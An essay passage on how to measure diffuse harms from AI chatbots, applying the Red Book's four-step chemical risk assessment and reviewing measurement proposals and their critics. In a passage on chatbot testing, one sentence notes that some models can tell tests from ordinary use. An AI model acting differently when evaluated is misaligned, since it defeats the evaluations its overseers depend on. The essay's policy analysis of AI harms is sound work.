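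The figure that is easiest to repeat has the weakest link to AI, and the study with the stronger link doesn't give a total. Yet job loss is a relatively easy harm to count, because the government has counted jobs every month for decades and almost everyone agrees that it is bad when young people can't find work. No comparable data on how well adults reason go back to 2005.

### The four steps of the Red Book

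American regulators had to deal with thinly spread harm from chemicals in the 1970s. New instruments could detect substances at a few parts per billion, and agencies had to decide whether such small amounts mattered. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, they produced wildly different estimates of risk from the same studies, because they made different assumptions. Companies sued, and so did public interest groups. After disputes over saccharin, formaldehyde and asbestos, Congress arranged for the study that became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. It divides the assessment of a risk into four steps:

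1. Hazard identification: can the exposure cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of harm change with the amount of exposure?
3. Exposure assessment: how many people are exposed, and how much?
4. Risk characterization: how much harm does this imply for the population, and how uncertain is the answer?

For students who use chatbots, the trials give a fairly good answer to the question about hazard, at least for mathematics practice. Surveys and logs could answer the one about exposure. The dose-response relationship is missing. The Turkish students had four practice sessions, and nobody knows whether a thousand sessions would do 250 times as much harm, or hardly more because students would learn to use the tool better. Without that relationship, researchers can't estimate a national toll, however good their data on exposure. (The attributable fraction is one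 way of doing the final calculation.)

An assessment doesn't always have to reach a total. According to the National Academies text, an agency may stop after identifying a hazard, either because it finds none or because the law lets it act without further analysis. One such American law, the Delaney Clause of 1958, forbade any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Regulators did not have to estimate how many people an additive would kill, but critics complained that the rule led regulators to overreact to studies in which rats ate unrealistic amounts.

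The Red Book also separates risk assessment, which estimates the harm, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, still keeps this distinction in its framework. When the two aren't kept separate, officials who want a product approved may choose methods that make it look safe and present their choice as a scientific finding. The same could happen when an AI developer decides whether its own test results are good enough to release a system.

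The Red Book committee did not expect its framework to settle scientific disputes. It recommended no radical reorganization of the agencies because, in its view, "the basic problem in risk assessment is the incompleteness of data". Scientists fill gaps in the data with default assumptions.

An invented example shows how much a default assumption can matter. Suppose researchers know that chatting with an AI companion for four hours a day makes 8 people in 1,000 seriously dependent. They have no data on lighter use, and 100 million people chat for fifteen minutes a day. If risk is proportional to dose, these people have one sixteenth of the risk, or 0.5 cases per 1,000, which comes to 50,000 cases. If chatting for less than an hour a day carries no risk, the total is zero, and the evidence is consistent with both totals.

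Radiation protection has relied on the proportional assumption since the 1950s, and reviewers have repeatedly endorsed it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider it and adopt fixed limits, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* objects that the order cited no new evidence, and concludes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". Defaults can also last through inertia. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) said that agencies had rarely replaced them with more detailed scientific arguments, although the guidelines allowed it.

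This is a serious problem, but researchers can reduce it by publishing the result under each plausible default, as de Kraker and Lipsitch recommend for resistant infections. A range from zero to 50,000 is of little use to a minister, but it does show that the next study should look at people who chat for fifteen minutes a day.

Dose-response assessment is also harder for chatbots than for chemicals because a company can change a chatbot's behavior overnight, while asbestos has the same effect on the lungs every year.

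### Current proposals

Šucha wants to treat AI as an environmental contaminant, whose effects build up across many systems that each look harmless. Governments would add measures of attention, emotional control and independent decision-making to surveys they already run, such as PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and the European Social Survey. For the first three years, researchers would study pilot groups with different amounts of exposure to AI. If exposure predicted nothing after researchers accounted for differences such as age and income, the case for regulation would weaken. Šucha also lists results that would count against each suspected effect, such as no decline in heavy users' attention over several years.

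This willingness to be wrong is the best part of the proposal. Its weakest part is a plan to simulate "synthetic populations" so that governments don't have to wait decades for real data. A simulated teenager becomes lonelier only if the programmer has assumed that chatbots make teenagers lonelier, so researchers can use the simulation to work out what that assumption implies, but not to test it. The new surveys would also begin after most people had started using AI, so researchers would have a baseline only for questions that were already in older surveys.

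The Center for Humane Technology would test chatbots as well as people. It imagines public scores for how well each chatbot supports critical thinking, handles a mental health crisis or encourages human relationships, and it hopes companies would compete on these scores as they do on coding tests. Such tests are cheap and need no comparison group, and a company could use them to fix a problem before anyone was hurt.

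The Center acknowledges several problems with testing. Many tests score a single reply, but dependence may develop over hundreds. Longer tests need a second AI to play the user and often a third to judge the conversation, and the judge may favor models from its own family. Researchers usually test the underlying model rather than the product people use, which has its own instructions and design. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use.

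Even a perfect test of this kind would measure a hazard, not a harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking whether AI systems follow ethical principles. One such measure is the share of a model's replies that contain offensive language, which doesn't show whether the replies upset anybody. The review found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one part of a system to harm that users experienced. Only 27 percent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and none covered cultural, economic or political harm to society.

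The review ends in early 2024, so it leaves out most tests of recent chatbots. But researchers still need to link chatbots' scores to what happens to their users, as Corley and colleagues linked doctors' detection rates in colonoscopy to their patients' deaths. That would mean showing that people who use a low-scoring product for a year end up worse off than similar people who use a high-scoring one.

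Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, put more emphasis on speed. According to the University of Cambridge, their proposals include public registries where people can report harm, and noting AI's involvement in existing records such as death records. A London inquest has already made a finding of this kind about online content. It concluded that Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017, had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". Platforms had shown her more than 2,100 items about depression, self-harm and suicide in her last six months.

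Registries would have many of the same weaknesses as incident databases, including the lack of a baseline. Orben and Matias's idea of "minimum viable evidence" is more original. Panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies, such as a change to a product's design. If a company obstructed independent research, the panel would require less evidence. A company may now benefit from withholding its data because the evidence against it stays weak, but under this rule withholding data would make intervention more likely.

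### Whether better measurement would settle the dispute

The Center for Humane Technology calls measurement a solvable problem. The Centre for Future Generations partly agrees, but it blames the lack of data more on the companies than on the methods, and calls it a political impasse. Both expect good evidence to lead to better rules.

Ralph Nader doubted this approach when it was applied to chemicals, calling it "massive overcomplication and overabstraction". He thought it moved a political fight into a framework that only looked technical. People who can afford experts have an advantage in such a fight. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, an article about Matias's work, describes how people who can see a harm in front of them feel unheard, or even gaslit, when scientists ask for more evidence.

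The sample sizes above support part of Nader's case. A company could demand a statistically significant result before it accepts any rule, and the demand would sound reasonable. If 90 percent of the comparison group already used its product, the study would need more than a million people, and possibly data that only the company has, while the product stayed on sale.

Peter Sandman, an expert on communicating risk, took a position between these two. He defined risk as hazard plus outrage, where outrage covers everything that upsets the public about a danger apart from its size. He thought experts tend to ignore the outrage, while the public tends to ignore the hazard. He called quantitative risk assessment the best tool for deciding how big a hazard is, but warned that officials who use it as an excuse to stop listening will make people angrier, until they no longer trust the numbers either.

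Outrage alone is a poor guide, though. People are outraged by harms they can picture, such as a chatbot that flirts with a child. They probably wouldn't be outraged by a slight decline in everyone's reasoning, which is the kind of harm where a count would help most.

Nader's objection is strongest when companies can keep raising the standard of proof after each new study. A regulator could make that harder by announcing in advance how large an effect would justify a rule and how strong the evidence must be. Companies and their critics would then have to argue about the standard before they knew which side the results would favor.
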